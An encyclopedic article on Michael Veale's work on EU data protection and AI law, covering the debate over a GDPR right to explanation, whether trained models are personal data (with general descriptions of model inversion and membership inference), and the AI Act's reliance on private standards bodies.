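# Michael Veale on the EU AI Act and algorithmic accountability

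## Veale's career and his work on automated decisions under the GDPR

Michael Veale is Professor of Technology Law and Policy at University College London (UCL) and a vice dean of its Faculty of Laws. He studies how European law governs machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data, and how using that software to sort people for loans, jobs or police attention affects their rights. He studied government and economics at the London School of Economics and sustainability policy at Maastricht, then took a doctorate in UCL's engineering faculty. His thesis, *Governing Machine Learning that Matters* (2019), compared data protection law with how public bodies were using machine learning in practice, to find where the two did not fit.

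He joined UCL Laws as a lecturer the same year and became a full professor in 2025. He is also a fellow of the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam. According to the University of Toronto's *Michael Veale* profile, he sits on the technology advisory panel of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority.

Much of his writing is for policymakers. He was lead author of *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, a 2019 report by the Law Society of England and Wales, and he has brought complaints to regulators about online advertising. According to Veale's own list of *Publications*, the House of Lords debated amendments in November and December 2017 that drew on an article he had written that year with Lilian Edwards, then professor of internet law at the University of Strathclyde. That article is the first of the four cases.

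### The GDPR's terms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data and has applied since May 2018. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. A record without a name still counts if someone could reasonably use it to single out the person it describes. The data controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A bank, for instance, is the controller of its customers' payment records. An independent data protection authority enforces the rules in each country.

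The GDPR gives data subjects rights against controllers. The right of access (Article 15) entitles them to a copy of their data and an account of how the controller uses it. In 2019, Veale used this right to get a record from Netflix of the choices he had made while watching the interactive film *Bandersnatch*. The right to erasure (Article 17) lets people have their data deleted in certain cases, such as when the controller no longer needs it. The right to object (Article 21) lets them stop a controller from processing their data on the basis of its own legitimate interests or a public task, unless the controller has compelling reasons to continue.

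Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion.

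Article 22 does not include an explanation among its safeguards. Recital 71 lists the same safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", a phrase that much scholarship has discussed. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create obligations of their own.

### Does the right exist?

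The argument began in 2016, when Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman asserted in a short workshop paper that the GDPR contained a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. The press took up the idea. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that no such right exists. They pointed out that an earlier draft of the regulation had included it and that legislators had left it out of the binding text, apparently on purpose. The regulation did include a right of access, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and her colleagues read this narrowly, as a right to learn how a system works in general. On their reading, a refused borrower could find out what kinds of data a credit model uses, but not why she was turned down.

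Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right later that year, though they thought the label hardly mattered. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it and lets her use her other rights, above all the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate general explanations from specific ones, because someone who understands how a model turns inputs into outputs, and who knows her own inputs, can work out why she got her result.

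In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale took a position between these two on the legal question. They thought Recital 71 and Article 22 were "shaky foundations" for a right meant to hold across the EU. They also found it odd that the safeguards apply mainly where the ban on automated decisions does not, so a person would gain a strong right to an explanation only after, say, consenting to the processing. They thought Article 15 was more promising. They disagreed with the view that it covers only the solely automated decisions of Article 22, since its text says controllers must give this information "at least" in those cases. But a recital also protects trade secrets, and they suspected that a similar protection in the 1995 directive explained why hardly anyone had used the right.

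### Why an explanation might not help

Their larger claim was that the right, even if it existed, would not cover most of the cases that had made people want it. One of the best known involved software that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the software was biased against black defendants. Article 22 would not have applied, because a judge made the final decision and the score was, at least nominally, advice. Most consequential systems in criminal justice, welfare or child protection similarly support an official who signs the decision.

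It was unclear how much the official must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, tried to settle this with guidance requiring that the human have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so merely approving it would not be enough. Veale and Edwards examined the draft guidance in a separate 2018 article. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, a shorter restatement of their case, Edwards and Veale (2018) still called the point unclear and untested. They also noted that the regulators thought targeted advertising could sometimes affect a person significantly, although other scholars had thought it could not.

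Advertising shows another weakness. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites and looked at the adverts that Google's system delivered. On one site, a name associated with black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. It is unclear whether the system made a "decision" about Sweeney, whose own name was among those affected, because she saw an advert she was free to ignore. The harm is much easier to see across everyone with such a name, but data protection law, which grew out of individual human rights, gives a group no remedy. Edwards and Veale remarked that Sweeney's route to an explanation would also have been circular. To rely on the stricter rules for sensitive data, she would have had to show that the system used race, which would have required something like an explanation of the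 system.

Then there is the question of what an explanation can contain. Edwards and Veale distinguished model-centric explanations, which describe a system as a whole (its purpose, training data, error rates and most important variables), from subject-centric ones, which start from one person's record. They described four kinds of subject-centric explanation:

- sensitivity-based: which changes to my data would have changed the result?
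- case-based: which people in the training data were most like me?
- demographic-based: what are the people who got the same treatment like?
- performance-based: how often is the model wrong about people like me?

Edwards and Veale thought explanations focused on a person's own case were more useful to that person than any general description of the model, and more feasible than lawyers supposed. A developer can often produce them by querying the model from outside, which avoids much of the trade secrets problem. But the method fits a simple approximation to one region of a complicated model, and the approximation is worst for unusual cases. People who ask for an explanation have probably had a result that seemed wrong to them, so they may well be unusual cases. If so, explanations would be least accurate for the people most likely to request them, though Edwards and Veale said nobody had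 tested this.

Binns, Van Kleek, Veale and colleagues (2018) studied how people respond to explanations of automated decisions. In three experiments, one in a laboratory and two online, participants read about decisions that had gone against someone, such as a refused loan, with different styles of explanation, and judged how just each decision was. They strongly disliked case-based explanations, which compared the person with a similar individual, although this style is arguably quite faithful to how machine learning works. Style made a clear difference only when the same participant saw several styles. When each participant saw only one, the scenario mattered more and hid any effect of style. Real applicants normally get one explanation, so the results give regulators little reason to prescribe a particular format. The decisions were also hypothetical, and someone who has actually been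 refused a loan may react differently.

Edwards and Veale also had a simpler objection, that people often want something other than an explanation. Mario Costeja González, whose case against Google established the "right to be forgotten" in 2014, wanted an old newspaper notice about his debts removed from the results for his name. He had no apparent interest in why the ranking put it there. Edwards and Veale also feared a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that few people have the time or expertise to use makes the problem look solved. They were thinking of online consent, which began as a protection and became a box that everyone ticks.

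### What they wanted instead

Edwards and Veale preferred remedies that put the work on controllers and institutions, mostly before a system goes live. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment wherever processing is likely to create a high risk for people, and they expected this to include most machine learning systems that make or inform important decisions. If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into the design. Article 42 encourages voluntary certification, which could apply to the software or to the whole process around it, with different standards for different sectors. Edwards and Veale also looked at the rights to erase data, possibly including from trained models, and to move it to another service,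 but these rights too depend on individuals acting alone.

*Enslaving the Algorithm* added a collective route through Article 80(2), which allows member states to let civil society bodies bring complaints without a data subject's request. These bodies would need to see the models and data, but courts had been reluctant to order disclosure. The paper therefore proposed secure depositories where outsiders could inspect both, modelled on the facilities where statistics offices let researchers work with confidential records.

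Edwards and Veale's own articles contain most of the best case against this programme. Organisations need not publish their impact assessments, so the public may never learn what they found. Certifiers depend on fees from the firms they certify, and TrustE, a privacy seal that many American companies relied on when they received European data, had a record of overlooking its members' breaches. The programme also moves the burden from individuals to data protection authorities, which helps only if the authorities can handle it, and Edwards and Veale themselves described them as underfunded and short of technical staff. When the ICO reviewed the online advertising industry in 2019, it called the impact assessments it had seen "generally immature", which is roughly the box-ticking that Edwards and Veale had worried about.

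A second study from 2018 supports their emphasis on how organisations build and run systems. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning in the public sector, in five countries, about how they handled fairness and accountability. The interviewees' difficulties often differed from those researchers were writing about. They worried about colleagues gaming a model, and about data whose meaning changed over time, for example when another department began recording something differently. They struggled to get departments to talk to each other, to add human knowledge to a model's output, and to pass on good practice that had taken years to learn. An explanation given to one benefit claimant would reveal hardly any of these problems, and a single assessment before launch would miss some of them, since data can shift long afterwards.

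In "Administration by Algorithm?" (2019), Veale and Irina Brass considered whether machine learning in government simply continues the earlier move to digital services or poses a new kind of problem for public administration. In 2017, Veale and Binns proposed three ways to look for discrimination without collecting sensitive data such as ethnicity. One was to have a trusted third party hold the data.

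### Decisions in several stages

Veale returned to Article 22 with the computer scientist Reuben Binns. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) is about decisions that have several steps, some automatic and some human.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. A scoring system bought from a vendor rejects the lowest 800, and a recruiter reads the other 200, with the scores displayed, and invites ten people to interview. The decisions about those 200 are apparently not solely automated. No human looked at the 800 rejected applications, though the employer can truthfully say that a recruiter takes part in its hiring. It is also hard to say whether the decision lies in the vendor's score, the cut-off the employer chose, or the recruiter's final list. Nor is it clear whether a court should judge significance by what the score could do to any applicant or only by what it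 did to the one who complains, who might have been rejected anyway. Even if the recruiter reads all 200 files with care, the software has already narrowed the pool, so a court that examines only the recruiter's step will overlook the stage at which most applicants were rejected.

Those are the paper's five complications, applied to one employer. Binns and Veale concluded that courts and regulators would struggle to find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022, thought the emphasis on the final decision was perhaps the most significant of the five, and pointed to a case then pending before the EU Court of Justice that would test it.

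### What the courts and legislators did

That case was SCHUFA, decided in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms, withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank would be unable to. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

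This answers one of Binns and Veale's questions for one common arrangement, and it weakens but does not refute the 2017 claim that Article 22 does not cover decision support. A national court still has to establish how strongly a bank, an employer or a judge relied on a score, and an organisation can always say that its staff consider other things. For the recruiter reading 200 files, the answer would depend on evidence of how often recruiters depart from the ranking, which a rejected applicant would struggle to get.

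The dispute over whether the right exists effectively ended in February 2025 with Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is very close to what Edwards and Veale had called a sensitivity-based explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

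Wachter and her colleagues were wrong about how the law would develop. Selbst and Powles were nearly correct, including about the purpose of the right, which the Court tied to a person's ability to contest the decision. Edwards and Veale identified the correct article but expected it to provide less than the Court found in it. Their practical doubts have held up better. In the case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, the Austrian data protection authority had sided with the customer, but the company contested the order and the authorities in Vienna then declined to enforce it. Few people would persist that long, and the ruling does not help a group whose members each suffer a small disadvantage.

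The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, directly addresses the gap for decision support. Article 86 applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system. Here, that covers most of the uses the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights, the organisation must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even if a human was involved in the decision. Edwards and Veale had praised a 2016 French law for the same feature. It required public bodies to disclose, on request, how far an algorithm had contributed to a decision and, where appropriate, how it had weighted the factors. Article 86 extends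 the idea to private companies. Each person must still know about the right and use it alone, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. That would make it easier for lenders and insurers to automate decisions, though the safeguards would stay. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the original article as still in force in the EU. The UK has already gone further and replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D, which permit most significant automated decisions if the controller provides safeguards, but keep the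 stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data.

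## Trained models as personal data

The GDPR gives people rights over personal data, but lawyers have usually treated trained models as intellectual property, which their owners may keep as trade secrets. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) asked what would happen if some models were themselves personal data.

If a trained model is not personal data, the GDPR leaves a gap between the model's training and its use. A company needs a legal basis to train a model on personal data, and it has duties again when it applies the model to someone. Between those two points, as Veale and colleagues read the law, nobody has data protection rights or duties over the model, so its owner can sell it or rent it out without telling the people whose data went into it. They thought the gap was growing because firms that could no longer trade data freely were trading models instead.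 They saw some good in this, since trading models spreads fewer individual records than data brokers do. But people may still have an interest in a model trained on their data. A lip-reading system, for example, becomes much more accurate for a speaker once it has trained on videos of that speaker, who might well want to know who has it now.

### How a model can leak its training data

In the paper's set-up, an organisation holds dataset A and has access to a model trained on dataset B, which it has never seen. Some people are in both datasets. The access may be "black-box", meaning the organisation can only send queries and read the answers, or "white-box", meaning it can inspect the model's structure and parameters. A model inversion attack recovers some of what B contained about the people who are also in A. Membership inference recovers only whether each person in A was also in B.

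In an invented example, an insurer knows the names, ages, weights and daily doses of customers who take a blood-thinning drug (dataset A). A hospital has trained a model on its patients' records (dataset B) to predict the right dose from age, weight and a genetic marker, and it lets the insurer query the model. One customer, Clara, takes 3 mg a day. The insurer enters her age and weight twice, once with each version of the marker. The model predicts 3 mg for the first version and 5 mg for the second, so Clara probably has the first. Inferring her marker this way is called model inversion. The insurer then notices that the model predicts Clara's dose far more precisely than it does for similar customers. Models tend to do better on records from their training data, so Clara was probably a patient at the hospital. Inferring that her record was in the training data is called membership inference,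 and if the hospital treats only one disease, it also reveals her diagnosis.

The inversion half of the example resembles a 2014 study of real dosing models, in which researchers used some demographic information to recover patients' genetic markers. The computer scientist Frank McSherry objected that this was ordinary statistical inference, which would work on a patient who had never given the hospital any data. This matters because a model that only reveals facts about people in general does not contain any particular person's data. Veale and colleagues' definition takes the objection into account, since they expected the recovered data to be more accurate for people in the training set than guesses about people outside it.

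Veale and colleagues also cited a team that re-identified people from models trained on survey data, with no false positives. The same team used black-box queries to reconstruct faces from a facial recognition system, well enough for skilled crowdworkers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Another group carried out membership inference against a model trained on hospital discharge records. Some models leak data without any attack, because a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, stores some of its training records. But Veale and colleagues knew of no attacks outside research, and said it was still unclear how effective they would be in practice.

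### The legal argument

The argument starts from pseudonymised data, which an organisation can tie to a person only with additional information that it keeps separately. For example, a hospital might replace the names in a medical file with code numbers and keep the list of names somewhere else. The GDPR still treats such a file as personal data. Veale and colleagues compared the model to the coded file and dataset A to the list of names. They thought the model should also count as personal data if one organisation has both and inversion works.

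The answer is less clear when different parties hold the model and dataset A. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, people are identifiable if the controller or another person could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice applied this test to the internet addresses of people who had visited German government websites. Only the visitors' internet providers could match the addresses to names, but the Court held that the addresses could still be personal data for the government because it had legal ways to get the providers' information. Veale and colleagues concluded that a model could be personal data even if someone else held dataset A. *Breyer* only partly supports this, because the Court excluded means of identification that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate effort.

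Membership inference raised a further difficulty because it reveals only whether someone was in the training set. Here they relied on *Nowak* (2017), in which the Court held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. The Court said that "any information" could qualify if its content, purpose or effect linked it to a person. On that reading, the fact that someone was in a training set is personal data, however trivial it may be.

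Veale and colleagues limited the claim to models that are open to such attacks. Other scholars had warned that the Court's approach could make almost anything personal data, even the weather, if a smart city used it to profile people. The 2018 argument does not depend on such a broad definition, and Veale and colleagues expected it to hold under a narrower one.

### What would follow

The most useful result would be public notices about where models came from. Controllers must tell people who receives their data, and recipients must tell them where they got it, though nobody could demand a copy of a whole model because it might expose other people's data. A company that buys a model would rarely have contact details for the people whose data it contains, and could argue that finding them would take disproportionate effort. Article 14 of the GDPR would then require the company to protect them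 in other ways, such as by making the information public. Companies would have to publish which models they had obtained and from whom, so outsiders could trace how models were bought and sold.

Individual rights would work less well. To erase one person's data, a developer must retrain the model without it, which is slow and costly, or alter the finished model, which hardly anyone could do in 2018. Even then the model would usually behave much as before, because a well-made model does not depend on any single record. The right to erasure would be effective only if many people used it together. Under the right to object, one person's objection might stop all use of the model, because each query draws on everyone's data at once. Veale and colleagues considered this reading possible but "highly problematic".

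Controllers would also have security duties. If a company passed on a model without a legal basis and someone inverted it, the company would probably be responsible for a data breach. The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the model would behave almost identically without any one person's record. Removing a person may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. In 2018 few companies could use differential privacy, and it worked badly for unusual people, who need a lot of noise to hide them and may need protection most. *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), by Yaghini, Kulynych, Cherubin and colleagues, including Veale, later found that these attacks succeed more often against some groups than others. Storage limits would apply too, so a developer might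 have to retire an old model or gradually reduce the influence of old data on it.

Veale and colleagues called this a "regulatory experiment" and "far from advisable as a foundation for future algorithmic governance". People's rights over a model would depend on whether it had a security flaw, which has little to do with how much harm it does. A damaging profiling system, for example, might be impossible to invert. A person who suspected a leak would also struggle to prove it, because she would seldom have the dataset needed for the attack.

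### Hamburg's opposing view

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper from the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, store no personal data. These models break text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. In the authority's example, the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts billions of numbers that capture how the fragments relate to one another in different contexts. The model therefore holds a tendency for "ller" to follow "Mü", but not the name itself. The Court of Justice had applied the term personal data to things like internet addresses and vehicle numbers, which refer to a particular person or to something that person owns. In the authority's view, a fragment or a probability refers to nobody, so it does not matter what means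 an attacker has.

The authority also doubted that attacks would change whether a model counts as personal data. A plausible address in a model's output may be invented, and an attacker can check it only against the original training data, which developers rarely publish in full. HmbBfDI thought such attacks might take disproportionate effort and might be illegal in Germany, which would exclude them under *Breyer*. It set aside inversion and membership inference because they show only what the training data probably contained.

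If this is right, an organisation could keep a language model on its servers without any data protection duties. People could not have their data erased from it, though they would keep their rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. An organisation could also use a model that another company trained unlawfully.

The argument about tokens would apply equally to any digital file, since all files consist of numbers that mean nothing on their own, yet a compressed list of patients is still personal data. HmbBfDI replied to a similar point about encryption that a key restores the whole original text, whereas nothing can restore a model's whole training set. But that difference does not protect a person whose phone number the model does output. The argument about effort is better because it follows the Court's own test, but under that test the answer depends on the model and the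 attack.

Research on memorisation has made it harder to defend the general claim that trained models are not personal data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted thousands of passages of training text from ChatGPT, some with people's contact details, for about $200 in queries. HmbBfDI objected that this sum left out the researchers' expertise and the nine terabytes of text they had used to check the results. The objection is partly fair, but a phone number can be checked by calling it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues found that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, though the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. Famous books appear in training data many times, which makes memorisation more likely, so the result is weaker evidence about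 a private person whose address appears once. In November 2025, a Munich court held in a copyright case against OpenAI that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were copies of the lyrics. Copyright law has its own tests, but that finding is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a model holds only fragments.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Article 29 Working Party, considered the question at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* cites *Algorithms that remember* and leaves national authorities to decide case by case.

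Some models, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about the people in the training data. For any other model to count as anonymous, the developer must show that two risks are "insignificant" for every person whose data it used: that someone could extract personal data from the model directly, and that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost of an attack and any other information the attacker might have. A model that anyone can download may need to be more resistant to attack than a model that only a company's own staff can use.

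The EDPB rejected the reasoning behind the token argument because information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. It also addressed one of the 2018 paper's objections by requiring developers to produce evidence that a model is anonymous, so individuals do not have to prove a leak. But this approach depends on the authorities having the technical staff to judge that evidence.

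The opinion then covers three scenarios in which a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully:

- The model still contains personal data, and the same developer uses it. An order to delete the data would stop the developer from using it further. Without such an order, the unlawful training may still make later use unlawful, depending on the case.
- The model still contains personal data, and another organisation uses it. That organisation should have checked how the developer made the model, including whether the data came from a breach or whether a court or authority had already found an infringement.
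- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect its use, though an authority can still act against the developer.

An authority can order a developer to erase a whole model if that is proportionate. Treating anonymous models differently gives developers a good reason to prevent leaks, but it may also let them keep benefiting from data they had no right to use.

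### Personal data for whom?

Veale and colleagues had relied on the rule that pseudonymised data remains personal data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice qualified that rule in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The Court held that whether pseudonymised data is personal data depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people. But the SRB had the key, and it should have told people that Deloitte might receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

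A model may therefore be personal data for the company that trained it, which may still have dataset B, but not for a customer with no matching data and no practical way to attack the model. The customer could then escape the duty to publish where its model came from, the most promising item on the 2018 list. The developer might still have to inform people of the model's recipients. A developer that lets anyone download its model would find it harder to rely on the ruling, since some of those people may have a suitable dataset A.

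The European Commission wanted to use the Digital Omnibus to add a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR. Its explanatory text, in a working paper of the Council of the EU (2026), says that information is not personal data for an organisation that lacks means reasonably likely to identify the person. According to a January Council of the EU paper (2026), the text also treats identification as unlikely where the law prohibits it, which is close to Hamburg's point about illegal attacks. A company holding a leaky model could then argue that the model contained no personal data for that company.

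National governments resisted the new definition, and in February 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a leaked Council draft had dropped it. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, also opposed the new definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position the Council agreed in October keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

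The European Parliament had not yet settled its position. In July, Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading its work, said the reform should not change the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The two members' draft report did not change it, but both intended to seek amendments on matters the draft had omitted, including the definition, according to Truth on the Market's *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse* (2026). In late November, a coalition of civil society groups, unions and academics was still campaigning against the package, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The narrower definition looks unlikely to pass, but nobody has formally withdrawn it.

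### Power without data

Veale has come to doubt that data is the right thing to regulate. In *When Data Protection by Design and Data Subject Rights Clash* (2018), Veale, Binns and Jef Ausloos looked at organisations that strip identifiers from data as a privacy measure, using Apple's voice assistant Siri and Transport for London's tracking of phones through station Wi-Fi as cases. Such an organisation can no longer find a person's record when she asks to see or delete it, so she can't exercise those rights, even though a determined outsider could still identify her. The paper recommended separate systems for handling requests, and impact assessments that state the trade-off openly.

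In 2020, Veale helped design DP-3T, a protocol for tracing contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each phone broadcasts random codes over Bluetooth, changes them often, and stores the codes it receives from phones nearby. When a user tests positive, her phone uploads the data other phones need to recognise its recent codes, and each phone checks for a match itself. No central database records who met whom. Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones. Some governments, including the UK's, wanted a central database, but their apps could not use Bluetooth reliably without the two companies' help. Veale supported the decentralised design, but he argued in the *Guardian* that the problem with the companies' toolkit was their control of the infrastructure, not privacy, because they could decide what a government's app was able to do even though they couldn't see anyone's contacts.

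He developed this in "Some Commonly-Held but Shaky Assumptions about Data, Privacy and Power", which he first posted in 2023. According to the summary in his *Publications*, a firm can, in the right conditions, replace data with the ability to "orchestrate a protocol", meaning to direct a computation across many people's devices. With secure multi-party computation, for example, phones can jointly build a model of spoken language without revealing what any user said. Veale had co-written a 2018 paper that used this technique to let a regulator check a model for fairness without seeing sensitive data. But a company that trained a model this way would never hold dataset B, and if the model did not leak, the model could pass the EDPB's test even though the company would still decide what it was for.

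"Denied by Design", another paper from 2023, examines how encryption affects outside scrutiny of platforms. Platforms increasingly encrypt the systems that recommend content and allocate resources, sometimes to protect privacy and sometimes to avoid liability for what they would otherwise see. Even the platforms' own developers can lack the data they need to improve these systems, so a researcher with a legal right of access may get very little.

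The argument has limits. Veale recognises that few firms can make millions of devices follow a protocol. The GDPR also applies to some firms that never see the data, because the Court of Justice has held that an organisation that helps decide why and how others process data can be a controller without having access to it. Such a firm would have duties to the people concerned, but it could often truthfully tell them that it had no record of them to show or delete.

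## The AI Act's delegation of rules to standards bodies

The AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they use personal data, so it avoids the dispute over what a model contains. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a professor of technology law at Radboud University in the Netherlands, welcomed the idea of stricter rules for riskier systems but doubted that several of the rules would work.

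The draft sorted AI into four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable: the draft banned some manipulative systems, some social scoring by public authorities, and police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing children.
- High: systems for hiring, education, policing, public benefits and four other areas had to meet a list of requirements before sale, as did AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.
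- Limited: people had a right to know when they were dealing with a chatbot, for example, or when a system was trying to read their emotions.
- Minimal: for everything else, the draft only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

The bans were narrower than they looked. A manipulative system was illegal only if it caused or was likely to cause someone physical or psychological harm. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers drive for longer than is safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this example bordered on "the fantastical".

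Whether to ban anything had been controversial since 2018, when the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise it. Two-thirds of the members represented industry, and some members soon said that industry pressure had made the group drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. Veale published a critique of those recommendations in 2020. But his main concern about the 2021 draft was the high-risk level, where companies would help write the detailed rules.

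### How hiring software reaches the market

The draft AI Act's approach to high-risk systems was based on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for product safety, which dates from 1985. Under this scheme, legislators set broad "essential requirements", private standards bodies supply the technical detail, and manufacturers check their own products.

The Act requires the vendor in the earlier example, whose scoring software rejected 800 of 1,000 job applicants, to train that software on relevant and sufficiently representative data. The Act does not specify whether the data should represent past applicants, the local workforce or the whole population, or how close the match must be.

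The Commission asks the standards bodies for a harmonised standard to fill in such details. A committee drafts it, and the national standards bodies collect comments and normally vote on it. The Commission then checks the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a vendor that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

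The vendor sets up a quality management system, writes technical documentation, plans how it will monitor the software after sale, and assesses all this itself. It then declares that the software complies, adds the CE mark and can sell it anywhere in the EU. It must give the documentation to the authorities if they ask, but doesn't have to publish it.

No public body examines the software before employers start using it. A medicine manufacturer, however, needs approval from a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency before it can sell its product. Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, also noted this contrast in her 2021 review of the paper for Jotwell. She thought the paper raised a wider question about how the choice of a legal regime, here product safety, shapes how people understand a technology.

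### Four objections

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called them "arguably the most important actors" in the draft AI Act, although its text never mentions them. They expected the real rule-making to happen there, because vendors have little reason not to follow the standards. A vendor can legally interpret the essential requirements for itself, but it would then have to work out what "representative" means and defend its answer to the authorities, while a competitor could buy the standard for a few hundred euros, follow it and be presumed to comply. Even a vendor that chose its own route had to take harmonised standards into account when managing risks. The legal scholar Harm Schepel had already called the Commission's claim that such standards are voluntary "pure fiction".

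Their second objection was that the people affected by high-risk AI would find it hard to take part in setting standards. Drafting a standard takes years of specialised meetings, and participants usually join through a national standards body. Consumer organisations had struggled with this process for decades, even for ordinary products. Affected people, such as rejected applicants or benefit claimants, mostly have no experience of standardisation and may have no organisation at EU level. Their elected representatives in the European Parliament can object to a bad standard but cannot stop it, because the Commission decides what happens next.

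The third objection is constitutional. Even a trampoline standard involves a judgement about how much risk of injury is acceptable. A standard for hiring software might have to settle whether the software should select men and women at the same rate or be equally accurate for both, two aims that can conflict. Engineers can measure whether software meets either aim, but those measurements don't determine which one the law should require.

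In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks to private bodies, but not wide discretion. Harmonised standards had avoided this rule because, officially, they were voluntary documents that private bodies wrote for private use. *Fra.bo* (2012) made that position harder to maintain. A German association had withdrawn its certificate for an Italian company's pipe fittings, which made them very difficult to sell in Germany. The Court held that the association, though private, had to respect the EU's rules on free movement of goods because in practice it controlled access to the market.

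Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the AI Act might therefore plant a "constitutional bomb" under the scheme. If courts accept that standards bodies are in effect making law, the Commission may have delegated more than *Meroni* allows, and a standard about discrimination is a more obvious target for legal challenge than one about trampolines. *Fra.bo* did not go that far, since it concerned a national certifier and the Court did not rule on delegation.

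Their last objection was that almost no one independent would check the vendors' work. The draft had pages of rules on notified bodies, the organisations (usually private certification firms) that inspect some products before sale. Yet among high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, only remote biometric identification needed this inspection, and only until harmonised standards existed. The final Act is similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of this year's amendments, where the list of notified bodies' tasks includes three kinds of standalone system (remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition) but not hiring software.

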